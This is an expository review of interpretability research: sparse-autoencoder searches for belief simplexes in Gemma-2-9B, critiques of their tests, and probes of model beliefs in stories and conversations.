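Planting a variable can show what a network is able to learn from text, but not which hidden variables existing language models track. In *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders*, Levinson (2026) searched Gemma-2-9B for such variables without choosing a target first.

A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites each activation as a sum of a few directions from a long list. For an activation $a$ it computes one number per feature and then rebuilds the activation from those numbers:

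$$z = f(Ea + e), \qquad \hat{a} = \sum_j z_j d_j + c.$$

The function $f$ sets negative or small values to zero, and $d_j$ is the direction of feature $j$. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, give the standard training objective as the average of

$$\lVert a - \hat{a} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_j |z_j|,$$

where the penalty $\lambda$ keeps most of the $z_j$ at zero. Training needs no labels. Levinson used a published autoencoder for layer 20 with 16,384 features, about 4.6 times as many as the residual stream has numbers. On average, about 68 features are active at each token.

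The search has four steps:

1. Group features whose directions lie close to a shared low-dimensional subspace. Levinson did this twice, with 512 groups and with 768.
2. For each group, rebuild the activations from that group's features alone.
3. Fit simplexes with two to seven corners to the rebuilt activations, using a neural network called AANet. It describes each activation by mixture coordinates, which are weights on the corners that add up to 1.
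4. Keep the groups whose fitting error stops falling sharply at three or more corners.

If a group represents beliefs about three hidden states, its mixture coordinates should be the model's probabilities for those states. Thirteen groups remained, with 4 to 26 features each, and eleven gave triangles while two gave tetrahedra.

Levinson first tried the method on a small transformer trained on a combination of three Mess3 sources and two Bloch Walks, the same kind of source that Shai and colleagues used to study factored representations. Five groups of features each matched a different part of the source. The mean R² for the beliefs was 0.61, and individual scores ranged from 0.31 to 0.89.

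This check is weaker than it seems. For one of the three sources, Mess3 with $x = 0.05$ and $\alpha = 0.85$, the current token alone explains about 80 per cent of the variance in the beliefs. Two of the three Mess3 scores, 0.31 and 0.72, are below this level, so features that only detect the current token could explain them. Levinson also reports the best of many settings, chosen by how well it matched the known beliefs, which can't be done in Gemma because the beliefs are unknown.

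### Do the mixtures predict anything?

The activations of a group of features can fill a triangle even if the features don't represent a mixture. If one feature responds to legal text, another to dialogue and a third to computer code, their activations spread over a triangle because each feature covers its own region. Levinson calls this a tiling artefact. To test for it, Levinson uses two linear models for each of 50 possible next tokens. One predicts the token's log-probability from the mixture coordinates, and the other predicts it from the best single feature in the group. The group passes if the coordinates predict significantly better across the 50 tokens. Levinson ran the test separately on activations near the corners and activations in the interior.

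Five of the thirteen groups passed at least one version. For comparison, Levinson built null groups by dividing the features at random and kept the three that passed the same geometric screening.

| Group | Features | Tokens won near the corners | Tokens won in the interior | Steering score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512_181 | 26 | 100% | 100% | not tested |
| 512_229 | 22 | 100% | 58% | not tested |
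| 512_471 | 10 | 0% | 84% | not tested |
| 512_504 | 22 | 0% | 100% | not tested |
| 768_596 | 6 | 98% | 16% | 0.419 |
| Three null groups | 17 to 51 | 0 to 22% | 0% | 0.150 to 0.358 |

In the caption to the main results, Levinson writes that one null group passes in the interior. But the results themselves show all three null groups winning no tokens there, and the abstract and main text also report no passes. The caption is probably a mistake, perhaps left over from an earlier draft.

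Five of the thirteen real groups passed and none of the three null groups did, but three null groups are too few to rule out chance. If the five passes had been distributed at random among the sixteen groups, all five would have gone to real groups 29 per cent of the time. Two of the null groups also have 47 and 51 features, far more than any real group, which gives them more single features to choose from and makes the test harder to pass. The p-values, some below $10^{-15}$, add little evidence, because a win on all 50 tokens produces such a value however small the margins, and the calculation treats the tokens as independent although they all come from the same activations.

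A bigger problem is that pure tiling can pass the test. Suppose three equally common contexts each have their own feature that is on only in that context, and a token's log-probability is −1, −2 or −3 depending on the context. The coordinates identify the context, so they predict the log-probability with an R² of 1. The best single feature can separate only one context from the other two and has an R² of 0.75. The coordinates predict better even though no mixture occurs, because they contain two free numbers and a feature contains one. A fairer comparison would use the best pair of features for a triangle and the best three for a tetrahedron.

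This may be what happened in group 768_596, which Levinson presents as the only case where prediction and steering agree. Its three corners seem to correspond to third-person, first-person and second-person text. But at each corner, a single feature supplies at least 97 per cent of the group's activation, and the automatic descriptions of those features mention programming terms, charitable donations and conversational phrases, not grammatical person. In the interior, where a belief would have to be a mixture, the coordinates also predict less well than single features do.

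For the steering test, Levinson pushed activations towards a chosen corner and had another language model judge whether the continuation fitted that corner's description. The score of 0.419 was the highest, but one null group reached 0.358. Levinson also points out that the judge could hardly recognise the second-person corner even in unsteered text. Levinson did not run the steering test on the other four groups that passed the prediction test, because their corners lacked clear enough descriptions, so "the only case" means one success in one attempt.

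Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, found that sparse autoencoders for Llama-3.1-8B spread a single curved structure over many partly redundant features. Regrouping the features for colours, days and temperatures by the similarity of their directions failed, but regrouping them by which ones are active together worked well. Levinson's grouping step uses a different method but also relies on directions alone, so it may have the same problem.

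Korznikov and colleagues froze parts of an autoencoder at random values before training. The frozen versions scored nearly as well as normal ones on standard tests (0.87 against 0.90 for interpretability, and 0.73 against 0.72 for editing the model's behaviour). If Levinson's search found as many triangles with a frozen autoencoder, the triangles would be weak evidence about Gemma. In *Markovian Circuit Tracing*, which uses sources with known rules, an autoencoder's features recovered the moves between hidden states no better than raw activations did, and did worse in the harder versions.

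The simplex may also be the wrong shape to look for. *Concept Component Analysis* (2026) proposes another unsupervised method, which tries to separate activations into log-probabilities for each concept. If models store beliefs as log-probabilities, the mixtures won't fill a flat triangle, although AANet can follow some curvature.

Levinson concludes that the results are preliminary and that confirming them would require datasets with reliable labels for the hidden states. Jerpelea's corpus has such labels. Running Levinson's search on the student, without giving it any information about the eight states, would test whether the method can find a belief that is known to be there. The weak steering would make this a hard test, and repeating the search with stronger steering would make a failure easier to interpret.

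### Beliefs in stories and conversations

Some researchers train probes to predict a model's own answers. In *Stories in Space*, Bigelow, Sarfati and colleagues (2026) gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct short stories and asked it to rate how happy, sad or frightening each story was, from 0 to 10, after every sentence. They fitted probes to predict these ratings from activations recorded while the model processed the story without being asked for a rating. On new stories, the typical error was 0.09 on a scale from 0 to 1, so the activations contained much of the information needed to predict the ratings even without the question.

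The result is weaker evidence about Bayesian beliefs. An average rating of 5 could mean that the model puts most of its probability on the story being moderately sad, or that it splits its probability evenly between 0 and 10. No rule determines how much a given sentence should change the rating, so nobody can compare the updates with those of an ideal observer. The probes were almost as accurate on a set of unrelated concepts, with an error of 0.11, so accurate decoding didn't depend on the concepts forming a structured space.

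The steering results are more informative. Steering along a probe's direction at one layer had little effect, but steering at seven layers at once worked. Bigelow and colleagues attribute the weak single-layer effect to later layers correcting the change. Jerpelea had the same problem with the teacher and solved it the same way. Steering towards sadness also raised the ratings for anger, and the distance between two emotions in the space of ratings partly predicted such side effects.

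A probe on conversations can have an exact target if the experimenter invents the user. In *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow* (2026), the hidden variable is a traveller's preferences, which an assistant has to infer over five rounds of flight choices. A Bayesian program calculates the correct belief before and after the last round. Probes recovered both beliefs from the fine-tuned models, starting at layers 15 to 25. As with Jerpelea's planted variable, the target is exact, but the variable was built into the fine-tuning data.

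Even a simple probe can give wrong readings in open conversation. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) fitted a probe in Gemma 3 that separates true from false answers to yes-or-no questions. They then replayed a conversation in which the assistant discusses its own consciousness. The probe still worked on basic science questions, but its readings reversed on questions about the topic of the conversation, so that false answers looked true. A science-fiction story that the prompt clearly presented as fiction had a much weaker effect.

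The reversal could mean that what the model represents as true has changed, or that the model is playing a role and the direction now means "true for this character". The Othello probes had a similar labeling problem, since "black" was the wrong label and "mine" the right one, but the rules of the game gave the correct board at every move. A conversation about consciousness has no comparable record of the correct answers, so the probe alone can't tell the two explanations apart.
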